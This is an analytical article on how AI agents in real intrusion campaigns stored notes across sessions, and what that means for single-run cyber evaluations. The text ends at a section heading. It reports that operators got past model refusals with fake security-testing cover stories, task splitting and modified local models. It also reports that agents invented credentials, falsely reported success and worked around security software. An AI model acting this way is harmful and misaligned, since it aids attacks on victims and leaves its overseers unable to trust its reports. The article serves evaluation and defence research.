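# Persistent memory in AI-run intrusions and the limits of single-run cyber evaluations

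## What do memory, a session and a test run mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions such as running programs, reading files and sending requests across a network. Since 2025, some intruders have handed most of the work of breaking into computer networks to such agents. In some of these intrusions, including an espionage campaign in September 2025, the agents kept records of what they had found and resumed work over several days. The companies and public bodies that test models for this ability mostly give an agent one attempt at a simulated attack and stop it when it reaches a step, time or spending limit. Whether the results carry over to a campaign of several days depends on how agents store information.

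To continue yesterday's work, an intruder has to know which machines and passwords it uncovered, what has already failed and what was planned next. This information is the operational state of the intrusion. Human intruders can remember much of it overnight, but an AI agent cannot, partly because of how it runs.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent; other agents follow much the same pattern. Software called the harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. For a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

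The model does not change during the cycle. It can use what happened on earlier calls only because the harness sends it the record again with each new call. Its apparent memory during a stretch of work is the text of that record.

That text has a maximum length, the context window, which engineers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). The current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. The instructions, the tool definitions, the model's own output and the results that the tools return all count towards it. An agent exploring a network collects results quickly. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls while working on a single request, which could exhaust the window. Problems can start before the window is full, because a model recalls its context less well as the context fills, an effect known as context rot.

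### What outlasts a session

A session is one continuous stretch of an agent's work. Unless the accumulated prompt is saved, it is lost when the session ends, and the next session starts with only the standing instructions. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a longer context window enlarges working memory but stores nothing across sessions. Saving the whole context to disk and reloading it is technically possible, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), but the model then has to process the full text at the start of every session, and there is no mechanism for updating or deleting single entries.

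Compaction lets an agent continue a session that would otherwise exceed its context window. When the history nears the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. It then continues with that summary and the five files it used most recently.

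A model has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter. Anthropic warns that an over-aggressive summary can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. In an intrusion, that might be an account name that looked useless in the first hour. The model can also make mistakes, and *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) observes that any error it makes enters the record permanently.

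Persistent memory is a record outside the context window that a later session can read, usually a set of files or a database. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one version, a directory of files that Claude can read and edit and that persists between sessions. The tool comes with instructions for the model to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context might disappear at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist, and that every later session read both at the start and update the log before it ends.

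The harness can also keep the record without relying on the model to take notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the harness writes each event to a log stored outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. (Anthropic calls this log the "session", which is not how the word is used above.) So whether an agent can recall the previous day's work depends more on the harness than on the model.

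Other agents or people may not be able to use a summary made by compaction. OpenAI describes the compacted item its service produces as opaque and not intended for people to interpret. It lets one agent continue its work but would be a poor briefing for a colleague. Plain notes can go to another session, another agent or a person, and passing on the operational state this way is a handover.

Security specialists use the word "persistence" for lasting access rather than memory. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a reference catalogue of attack and defence techniques, defines it as keeping access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. An intruder can have persistent access without persistent memory, or the other way round. If the agent's notes are lost, the access remains, but the agent will not know about it in its next session. An administrator who resets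 every password may lock the intruder out of the network, even though the notes still describe it quite well.

### What happens in a test run

A test consists of tasks, each with fixed inputs and a fixed criterion for success, and a run is one attempt at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual setup, in which the agent starts in a clean environment and works through its loop. A grader, often a short program, then checks the result. Because the same agent may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, evaluators repeat the task and report how often the agent succeeds. As Anthropic stresses, they are always testing the model and the harness together. If the harness gives the agent nowhere to keep notes, the agent will show no skill at keeping them.

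Evaluators have good reasons to require a clean start for each trial. Leftover files can cause failures unrelated to the agent, and they can also inflate scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. This contaminates a test, but in a campaign lasting several days, agents normally work by reading what earlier sessions left behind.

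The clean start also means that repeated runs do not add up to a long one. If an agent has a 10% chance of success in each independent run, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%. But if the task needs more work than the limit on a run allows, the chance of success is zero in each run and zero across all ten. This is true however close each run came, because the tenth run starts with no more information than the first.

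Inspect, the test software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, can limit a run in six ways, which UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines: clock time, working time, messages, turns (a turn is one call to the model), tokens and cost. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about joint work with the security company Irregular, explains that limits stop agents that are stuck with no realistic prospect of finishing, and keep tests affordable and comparable. When a run hits a limit, Inspect still scores it, nearly always as incorrect. Statisticians would call such a run censored, because it shows that the agent had not succeeded by that point but not whether it would have succeeded later.

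A token limit can stop an agent while most of its context window is still empty. By default, Inspect counts the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and the model re-reads its history at every call. Suppose each cycle adds 2,000 tokens. After 100 cycles, the history is 200,000 tokens long, a fifth of a current Claude window, but the model has processed about 10 million tokens in total (2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100)). A cap of 10 million would therefore stop this agent after about 100 cycles.

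Most tests of attack skills use one of two formats. In a capture-the-flag task, which comes from hacking competitions, the agent must exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many connected steps. UK AISI began building ranges because capture-the-flag tasks are too simple and unrealistic and rarely include defenders' monitoring, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). Real operations are longer still, taking weeks or months of an expert's guided effort, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

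### From Monday to Wednesday

In a hypothetical intrusion, an agent works for someone who might be a hired tester or a spy; its record-keeping is the same either way. On Monday, the agent maps the network, finds forty machines and obtains three working passwords. The next step would be to enter a server with customer records, which only the person in charge can approve. The agent asks for approval and its session ends. On Tuesday, an administrator changes one of the three passwords, as happens every quarter. On Wednesday, the approval arrives and a new session begins, in which the agent has only its notes to work from.

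For that session to pick up the work, the notes must hold:

- the goal, and which decisions the agent may not take alone;
- the machines it found, and which of them connect to which;
- each password, with the place where it worked and the time of the last successful try;
- what the agent attempted without success, and how each attempt failed;
- the pending request: what exactly the agent asked for, and which steps depend on the answer;
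- the next step, and an alternative in case something blocks it.

The times are easy to leave out of the notes, but they matter a good deal on Wednesday, when one password fails. If the notes show that it worked at four o'clock on Monday, the agent can infer that something has changed since. The change may be routine, or a defender may have noticed the intrusion, and either way the agent should treat the rest of Monday's map with some suspicion. If the notes contain only the password, the failure could equally mean that the agent copied it down wrongly on Monday. Anthropic's advice for software projects, to mark an item complete only after checking that it works, helps prevent the same confusion.

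The person's approval may also be out of date, because the plan they approved may have relied on the old password. The new session can judge whether the approval covers a different route only if Monday's notes recorded the request precisely.

An ordinary single run contains the first part of this story and little of the rest.

| Part of the story | Does an ordinary single run contain it? |
|---|---|
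| Mapping the network and finding passwords | Yes |
| The context filling up, followed by compaction | Yes, if the run is long enough |
| Waiting two days for an approval | Hardly ever, because a clock limit would end the run |
| A password changing while the agent is idle | Only if the designer builds it in |
| Starting again from an earlier session's notes | No, because every run starts clean |

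The wait depends more on custom than on technology. Inspect can hold an agent until a person approves an action, and it does not count the delay as working time. The delay does count toward clock time, and UK AISI advises evaluators to always set a clock limit alongside a working limit. A two-day wait would need a clock limit of more than two days.

Compaction is the closest to Wednesday's fresh start, because in both cases the agent continues from a shortened record. But after compaction it continues immediately, in a network that normally has not changed. A run with compaction therefore tests whether the agent can work from a summary, but it is a weak test of whether the agent can recognize which parts of an old record are out of date.

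When a run fails, it is easy to confuse two questions: whether the agent had enough budget, and whether the test included any interruption. An evaluator can investigate the first by raising the limit and counting how many more runs succeed. Raising the limit doesn't add an interruption, because even with a hundred times the tokens, the agent still works straight through in a static network. Testing an interruption doesn't require a large budget either. Two twenty-minute sessions, with one password changed in between and only the notes carried over, would be enough to make an agent resume work from notes that may be out of date.

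## How did the espionage campaign of September 2025 carry its work across days?

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company discovered in mid-September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, was using Claude Code to break into networks. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In an extortion case Anthropic reported a few months earlier, people still directed the attack closely.

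The work stopped and restarted repeatedly because the people in charge kept office hours. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that they mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends and one Chinese holiday off. His colleague Logan Graham told Congress in December 2025 that they also took lunch breaks (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

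Anthropic treats these hours as a clue to who the intruders were. Because the hours come from usage logs, they also suggest that Claude itself was idle on most nights. If so, everything it had learned about a target had to be kept through a gap of 15 hours between weekdays and 63 hours over a weekend.

Anthropic says the sessions spanned multiple days, but not how long the group spent on any one target. It detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, then spent another ten days mapping it and banning accounts. Everything from that first attack to the end of Anthropic's response therefore took at most three and a half weeks.

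### The framework and its files

The group built a framework, a program that stood between its operators and Claude Code and ran much of the campaign. In Klein's account, an operator entered a target and clicked a button. The framework then started Claude on reconnaissance, often against several targets at once.

The campaign's framework split each attack into narrow technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The instances accessed ordinary open-source security tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. The framework combined their findings from many sessions, tracked each attack's progress and moved it from one phase to the next. It based each new request on what the instances had found so far.

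Each target had a separate context, so findings from different companies did not get mixed up. Graham told Congress that the group also spread the work over many accounts, each with its own instances of the model. This was partly for disguise. Each job looked harmless on its own, and the operators told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Splitting the work also meant that an instance that saw only one small job could not hold the state of the whole attack, so that state had to be kept elsewhere.

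The campaign carried some of its work across days in files. As the attack progressed, Claude wrote structured notes in markdown, a plain-text format, recording the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had collected, the techniques it had used and how far the attack had got. Anthropic says these files helped the group resume after interruptions, hand work from one operator to another and decide what to do next. In a shorter web post with the same title as the full report, Anthropic adds that the files would help the framework plan the next stage.

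The notes covered much of what an agent needs when it returns to a network after two days. Anthropic does not say whether they included failed attempts, the time a password last worked, or approvals the agent was still waiting for.

The two accounts also differ on when Claude wrote the files. The web post puts the documentation in a final phase, after the data theft, while the full report describes Claude writing throughout. A summary written at the end could help the next team, but only notes written along the way could help someone resume an unfinished intrusion. The full report is more detailed on this point and is probably more reliable.

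What passed to other teams is less clear. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed persistent access to additional teams once the first intrusions had collected what it wanted. Such access, for instance the hidden account that Claude created in one intrusion, can be handed over without any notes. Anthropic describes notes passing between operators and access passing to other teams. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) conflates the two and says the notes passed between teams. A team with only the access would have had to map the network again.

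### Hours of work between decisions

Anthropic gives timings for two parts of an intrusion.

| | From first scan to foothold | Taking data from a database |
|---|---|---|
| Work by the AI | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 6 hours |
| Work by a person | 2 to 10 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| What the person decides | Whether to go ahead with the break-in | Which data to take out of the network |
| When the person decides | Partway through, before the break-in | At the end |

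In the first sequence, Claude examined the target, prepared an attack and wrote a report on it. It then waited for a person to approve the attack before it entered the network and explored it. The approval divides the sequence's one to four hours into two shorter stretches. In the second sequence, nobody had to approve anything until Claude had extracted, sorted and summarized the data. So the longest stretch that Anthropic documents without a human decision is about six hours.

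According to the web post, each intrusion involved perhaps four to six critical decisions. If one to six hours of AI work preceded each decision, an intrusion took between four and 36 hours of AI work. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two examples are typical, but it shows how a campaign can last for days without any agent working that long. If an intrusion lasted a week, even 36 hours of work would have left the agent idle on that target for nearly four-fifths of the time.

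The campaign probably spent much of that time waiting for people. Klein says Claude did not move from its first survey of a target to testing for weaknesses until a person had reviewed the results. If Claude finished a report at 6:30 in the evening, for example, it would have had to wait until nine the next morning for a review that took a few minutes. Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude actually waited for any review.

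The timings also help to interpret the figure of 80 to 90%. In the two examples, people account for about 1% to 14% of the combined working time, mostly below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic attributes to them overall. The overall figure presumably includes other work, such as choosing targets, but this is uncertain because Anthropic describes it in one place as a share of tactical work and in another as a share of the whole campaign, while Graham described it as a share of tasks. It may not include building the framework, which Klein said was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. Graham's estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team also seems to describe the campaign once the framework existed.

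A six-hour test run could contain any one of these stretches of work in full, which is encouraging for test designers, but it could not cover the night between them.

### Who did the remembering?

Anthropic gives more than one account of how the campaign kept its progress across days. In its passage on autonomy, it writes that Claude "maintained persistent operational context across sessions spanning multiple days", so operators did not have to reconstruct the progress by hand. In its passage on the architecture, it calls Claude an "execution engine" inside a larger system and writes that "the orchestration logic maintained attack state", but in the preceding paragraph it describes Claude itself as the orchestration system that split attacks into tasks. Elsewhere, Anthropic writes that the markdown files made it possible to resume the work and that the custom tool servers helped the agents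 keep their state.

According to MITRE's catalogue entry on the campaign, the group operated dedicated servers that ran commands, coordinated tools and kept the operational state between sessions, while the markdown files were stored on local systems. This account is clearer than Anthropic's, but it is probably not independent evidence, because almost every line of the entry cites the same reference and the wording closely follows Anthropic's. The entry also classifies the servers as infrastructure that intruders take over from someone else, a detail that is not in Anthropic's report.

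The passage about Claude's persistent context could be true of Claude Code and the framework together, but not of the model alone, since a model remembers only what software sends it. Most likely, Claude wrote much of the record, and the group's software stored it and fed parts of it to later instances.

It is still unclear who chose which parts to feed back, and Anthropic may not know. It says it can see only how people use Claude, and the framework was the group's own software. Anthropic could presumably read a prompt that contained Monday's findings, but it might not be able to tell from the prompt whether a program, a person or another instance of Claude had selected them.

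Whether Claude or the framework chose what to carry forward affects what a test of the model can show. If Claude decided what to write down, and a fresh instance could resume the work from those notes, then continuity was partly an ability of the model, and testers could measure it by giving the model somewhere to keep notes and interrupting it. If the framework did the selecting and gave each instance a short, well-prepared job, the model did not need to be good at sustaining a long campaign. A test with a simple harness would then measure how well the model did the jobs, but would underestimate what a group with a good framework could achieve with it.

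The evidence leans towards the framework having contributed more than the model. Klein remarked on how hard the framework was to build, and the attack was split into jobs whose purpose Claude could not see. The strongest evidence for the model's contribution is the notes, which Anthropic says Claude produced without human help at every phase. Both may have been necessary. Nobody has published a comparison of the same attack with and without the files, or with a different model inside the same framework, so how much each contributed is unknown.

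### Invented passwords

Anthropic writes that Claude frequently overstated its findings to its operators and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham told Congress that the models also reported success when they had failed. The operators had to check everything Claude claimed, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

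This is hard to reconcile with the timings, because two to ten minutes is not long to check up to four hours of work by an agent that often exaggerates. The operators may have done some of their checking outside the reviews that Anthropic timed, let the framework do it, or missed some of the errors. Anthropic does not say which. Soon after the report came out, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in remarks quoted by CyberScoop that outsiders did not know where the model had hallucinated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were.

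An agent's errors become more serious once they are in its notes. If an agent invents a password and tries it a minute later, the attempt fails while the surrounding events are still in its context. A new session the next day has only the note. If the password fails then, the agent may wrongly conclude that defenders changed it and abandon a safe route.

A false report of success can do more damage, because nothing prompts anyone to check it. If the notes wrongly list a server as one Claude has searched, the next session will skip it, and the mistake may never be found. The framework would also pass the error on, since it based later requests on earlier findings. An instance given only a narrow job would have little chance of noticing that something did not fit with the rest of the operation.

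Small error rates add up when a plan depends on many entries. Anthropic gives no error rate, but if each entry in the notes had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a plan that relied on ten of them would have only about a 60% chance of having all ten right (0.95¹⁰). Testing each password again before using it would catch some of the errors, and Anthropic describes Claude systematically trying stolen credentials to see what they opened. A claim that a document is secret or that a search was complete can't be checked as quickly.

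These are possible effects of such errors. Anthropic does not say whether a false entry ever misled a later session.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic does not say how many tokens the campaign used, how many sessions it took, how long the sessions lasted or how often a new session had to continue an earlier one's work, all of which are basic figures for a study of memory. It calls the resumption "seamless" but does not describe an instance of it. It also does not say which Claude model the group used or how often individual tasks failed.

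The figures it does give cannot fill these gaps. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. But 2,000 requests at two per second take about 17 minutes, so the peak may have been brief. (The web post at first said thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected this the next day.)

The campaign's low success rate, a handful out of 30, is also hard to interpret. Graham said that most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic does not say at which stage. Anthropic also ended the campaign itself by banning the accounts, so some of the intrusions counted as failures may only have been unfinished, as in a censored test run.

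Critics were more concerned with whether anyone could check the story. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with such reports. These are traces, like web addresses or file fingerprints, that let others recognize the same intruder. Anthropic published none, and it did not name the victims or the tools. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were off-the-shelf ones that existing defences could already detect, and that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes at length a post by another specialist, who writes as djnn and complained that little of the report was verifiable. The Stack contrasts the report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier, with indicators,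 on a China-linked group that used language models.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in how the public sees such cases, though publicity about spies using Claude could also hurt the company. The accusation is a reason to want better evidence, but it does not show that any claim in the report is false.

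Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have built something in-house. She suggested to CyberScoop that the group may have wanted people to notice. If this speculation is right, the campaign is a poor guide to how more secretive groups keep records. They would have good reason to run the model and its memory on their own machines, where no AI company could read the logs.

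Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to release them publicly. Graham repeated under oath that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers. This answers part of the criticism, since some outsiders could have looked for the same traces. The coverage by CyberScoop, The Stack and BleepingComputer includes no confirmation from any of them.

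Outsiders would have learned little about memory even from a full set of indicators. A list of addresses can help confirm that an intrusion took place, but it cannot show whether Claude or the framework kept track of it. To find that out, outsiders would need the kind of material Easterly asked for, such as prompts, failures and an account of how the chains of agents ran. It seems reasonably certain that the campaign took place, given the sworn testimony and the private sharing. But the claim that it resumed smoothly over several days rests on a few sentences from one company, which saw only part of the system.

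Anthropic has since become more open with technical evidence. Its next major threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), included indicators of compromise, and security experts largely applauded it, according to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). But the threat report's cases begin in December 2025, after GTG-1002's campaign was over.

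## Did later intrusions keep state in the same way, and did it help them?

Later intruders kept their state much as GTG-1002 did, mostly in plain files that a new session could read. Outsiders have seen more of these files than of GTG-1002's, because several intruders left the servers that stored them open to the internet. It is harder to tell whether the records made the attacks more successful. The best-documented effect of a saved record in these cases is a mistake that wasted the intruder's effort.

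Six campaigns allow a comparison. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes GTG-2002, a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms shortly before the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two undergraduates.

Security researchers found the other four on exposed servers. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (Hunt.io, 2026) covers intrusions into government systems in June 2026. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (Hunt.io, 2026) covers a separate campaign built around a program called SecFlow. Malbear Labs found the records of an attack on a European telecom, which it named Operation Snowball. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes that research.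 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an operator in Zhuhai, China, who ran the Chinese model DeepSeek through an open-source framework called Hermes Agent.

| Campaign | Known duration | What the records held | What people did | Result | What investigators saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | About a month | Standing instructions, stolen credentials | Directed the attack closely | Data theft and extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations | Use of Claude |
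| GTG-10007 | At least a month | Targets, credentials, progress, standing instructions | Built the workflows, used their output, joined some intrusions | Break-ins at an education company and a retailer, citizen records from a government agency | Use of Claude |
| Government intrusions, June 2026 | Five days of recorded sessions | Session files, with separate folders for some targets | Some hands-on work | Break-ins at Thai and Afghan government systems and two Taiwanese companies | Two exposed servers |
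| SecFlow | At least mid-May to early August 2026 | Target files, session history, evidence, attack procedures | Set short objectives | Break-ins at a Chinese district government, an education platform and a campus-card system | Five exposed servers |
| Operation Snowball | More than two weeks | Over 70 session transcripts, the agent's own reports | Checked in briefly | Access to the telecom's network; larger claims unconfirmed | One exposed directory |
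| Hermes Agent | One AI session, plus manual attacks over several days | Reusable procedures, session logs | Gave the agent one known task, did the rest by hand | Nothing by the agent; manual data theft from three organizations | One exposed server |

### Instructions, findings and session logs

Some of these records hold instructions on how to attack, and others hold findings about a particular target. Only the findings are operational state.

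GTG-2002's best-documented record was a CLAUDE.md file of instructions, which Claude Code uses as a standing guide. The operator supplied the file, and Anthropic writes that it gave the model "persistent context for every interaction". It contained attack methods, rules for choosing targets and a cover story about authorized security testing, and would stay the same unless somebody edited it. A new session could therefore work in the operator's preferred way, but it could not learn from the instructions alone which passwords had worked the day before.

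Some evidence suggests that GTG-2002 kept findings too. Anthropic writes that Claude could systematically track stolen credentials, but doesn't say where it recorded them. One example in the 2025 report is a summary that lists the current target and the ones the operator had abandoned, much like the summaries that compaction produces. Anthropic labels these examples as simulated, so they illustrate the type of record but are poor evidence of what the real ones contained.

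The Hermes Agent operator also put effort into instructions. Unit 42 concludes that the operator designed the system to save successful procedures and reuse them in later sessions. One was a template for finding exposed machines with a search engine, which would be useful against almost any target but contains no information about specific ones.

GTG-10007 is the closest match to GTG-1002. According to Anthropic, the group saved its target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the state of each operation between working sessions, so it could resume any session mid-campaign. Some of its agents also kept working while their owners were away. One workflow surveyed networks in rounds, wrote each round's findings to a project memory and used them to add targets for the next round. GTG-10007 could therefore use some of the night hours, whereas Claude was probably idle on most nights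 of GTG-1002's campaign.

SecFlow divided its work among specialized agents, called workers, that shared a file system. Hunt.io found that the server kept target files, evidence and the history of earlier sessions, so later workers had access to what earlier ones had discovered. The operator could run a worker on Claude, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen without changing SecFlow's description of the task. The framework clearly held the memory, and the models were interchangeable. Whether the same was true of GTG-1002 is still an open question. If Anthropic had banned the SecFlow operator's account, another model could in principle have continued from the same files.

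According to Hunt.io, DeepSeek did the reasoning in the June 2026 intrusions while Claude Code ran the commands and kept the sessions going, so Claude Code served as a harness for another company's model. The operators saved their work on Taiwanese targets in dedicated folders, but they named their files inconsistently. Hunt.io takes this as a sign that several people worked independently, so they may not have passed much work to one another.

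Hunt.io also infers from 980 files about one Thai government system that the intruders were inside it for a long time. The number of files is weak evidence of that when an AI agent is involved, because an agent can write hundreds of files in an afternoon. The dated sessions run only from 8 to 12 June.

Operation Snowball has the longest record of sessions, with seventy transcripts in a little over two weeks. That is about five a day, so the agent must have started afresh many times, unless some of the transcripts came from agents running in parallel. The operator followed up on a list of weaknesses the agent had compiled, so at least that list outlasted the work that produced it. Mascellino does not explain how a new session picked up from the previous one.

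### Attacks that finished the same day

Intruders also use shared records in attacks that are over within hours. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which the intruder took less than ten hours to do what would normally take human teams about two weeks. Agents used structured Markdown files to pass information to one another and from session to session. One agent mapped the network while others searched the company's code for passwords. Agents working in parallel need a shared record even when the attack runs without a break, because a password found by one agent is useless to the others until they can read it.

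The same intruder set up overlapping forms of persistent access, including altered cloud accounts and stored login keys. The intruder also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the victim's security and left it behind.

Google's threat analysts investigated an even faster case, in which a financially motivated intruder used a team of agents to run a large credential-theft campaign, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The intruder first broke into an organization's cloud systems, then assembled the framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions, SiliconANGLE reports in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. The six hours include both building and launching this framework, according to CyberInsider. This intruder also used Markdown files, but they were playbooks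 prepared in advance that told the agents how to scan and handle errors, so they resemble GTG-2002's instructions more than GTG-1002's notes.

Several other intrusions were about as fast, or faster. Anthropic found that in one, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud environment in roughly three hours. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, December 2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider, which Microsoft linked to the tool CyberStrikeAI, in which the intruder planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes.

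These cases suggest that an agent can do serious damage without remembering things overnight. A six-hour attack would fit into a single test run, as would the longest unsupervised stretch of GTG-1002's campaign. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to move toward attacks that are too fast for defenders to respond to. If he is right, memory across days will matter more to spies, who often want to stay in a network for months, than to thieves.

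However, these short times do not cover the whole operation. The six hours in Google's case began after the intruder had gained a foothold in the cloud systems, and exclude whatever the intruder did with the credentials afterwards. An extortionist may need to keep track of stolen data and negotiations for weeks, even if the intrusion itself took only an afternoon.

### How often people stepped in

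In Operation Snowball, the operator mostly left the agent to work on its own. Many of the recovered messages were as short as "Go on" and "Stop". In others, the operator chose a range of machines to attack and put three internal ones off-limits. When security software blocked its tools, the agent changed its approach without being asked, and in one case wrote a replacement tool. Malbear, as quoted by Mascellino, concluded that the operator had delegated the intrusion and "checked in asynchronously to review progress".

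An operator who checks in like this depends on what the agent has written down. The agent's reports mention subscriber billing records and millions of patient records, but Malbear does not say whether it checked these claims with any victim. Claude exaggerated its findings to GTG-1002's operators, and there is no reason to assume the Snowball agent was more reliable. The session transcripts are better evidence because they record what happened as the agent worked. According to Malbear, they show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials.

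The operator of BOSSAI, a system of 12 agents, went further and told the agents not to bother them. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator based in Taiwan who targeted hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services and the theft of medical and personal data. But left to themselves, the agents skipped potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they judged them out of scope. Closer supervision might have caught this.

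Commercial models helped BOSSAI's operator build the infrastructure but refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them, so the operator switched to locally run models modified not to refuse. These were less capable and made frequent mistakes. Acronis notes that agents can generate more data than one person can handle, and BOSSAI's agents added to their operator's work in this way. Saved data is therefore useful only if a person or program works out which parts are true and worth acting on.

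In the Hermes Agent case, the human operator did the sustained work. The operator targeted a Malaysian government body by hand over several days, refined the attack and later returned through a proxy to hide its origin. The operator also stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 servers belonging to others without using the autonomous agent.

The agent's one recovered session, from 7 May 2026, accomplished much less. It found 84 installations of one product, concluded that probably none were exploitable and searched for a more promising weakness. It then examined dozens of installations of another product and did not get into any of them either. Unit 42 says the agent failed narrowly, because ordinary settings on the targets had blocked the attacks. This seems generous, since the agent found no target without those settings. But the log breaks off there, so the session resembles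 a censored run.

In Anthropic's 2026 cases, some operators used Claude as an engineering assistant, some had it carry out attacks while a person chose each target, and some let groups of agents work on several victims for hours or days with little supervision. People generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. This is a strong reason not to judge the harm an agent does by its independence or by how long it can work alone.

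### A false success in SecFlow's files

The clearest evidence of how a saved record affected an intrusion comes from SecFlow, where the record hindered the intrusion. The system recorded that an attack on a login component had succeeded, although the evidence did not support this. Hunt.io found that the claim carried over into later tasks. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet workers kept receiving assignments to install remote-control tools based on the original claim.

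The operator had tried to prevent such errors with written procedures in SecFlow, which required a worker to reproduce a result and show evidence of its impact before accepting it as a finding. Either a worker didn't follow the rule or the claim got into the shared files some other way. The failed tests should have corrected it fairly quickly. Suppose a worker initially gave the claim a 90% probability of being true, and each test would fail half the time if the weakness were real and every time if it weren't. After five failures, that probability should have dropped to about 22%, and after 27, to almost nothing. Hunt.io doesn't say whether the failures never reached the shared record or whether the workers saw them and carried on anyway.

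GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report, ran a workflow that retested the agents' findings for working access and added only the viable ones to a running report. This check would probably have kept SecFlow's false claim out of the record. GTG-50020 still failed to get what it most wanted, access to an unreleased Claude model, despite trying more than a dozen ways.

The harm saved records do is easier to trace than their benefit, so SecFlow doesn't show that they do more harm than good. If an agent enters a server on Wednesday with a password from Monday's notes, the log doesn't show whether it needed the notes or might have found the password again in ten minutes. But if agents spend 27 tests on a break-in that never happened, hardly anything except the false record can explain it.

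The evidence that saved state helped is more indirect. Hunt.io concludes that SecFlow made the campaign faster and broader by splitting work among specialist agents and carrying context between them. This is plausible, but Hunt.io had no similar campaign without shared files for comparison, and splitting the work may explain most of the gain. The evidence of the deepest break-in, at the district government, was also on a different server from SecFlow's saved sessions. Hunt.io attributes the confirmed compromises to familiar weaknesses, such as exposed services and stolen credentials.

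GTG-10007's survey workflow comes closer to showing a benefit, because each round needed the previous round's stored findings to choose new targets. The workflow produced a longer list of places to attack, but Anthropic does not trace any of the group's break-ins to it.

There is also a more general reason to think that keeping state helped. A model starts each session afresh, so a later session that relied on an earlier discovery needed some record of it. This argument is sound, but it applies equally to the operator's own notes, and it can't be used to estimate how much time a record saved or how many break-ins would have failed without one.

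Differences in operators' skill complicate any comparison between campaigns. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found that people who used AI for hacking varied widely in sophistication, depending on how much they already knew. Someone who can build a system like SecFlow would probably do better than most intruders even without its memory. If campaigns that kept good records succeeded more often, much of the difference might come from the people who ran them.

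### Which campaigns come to light

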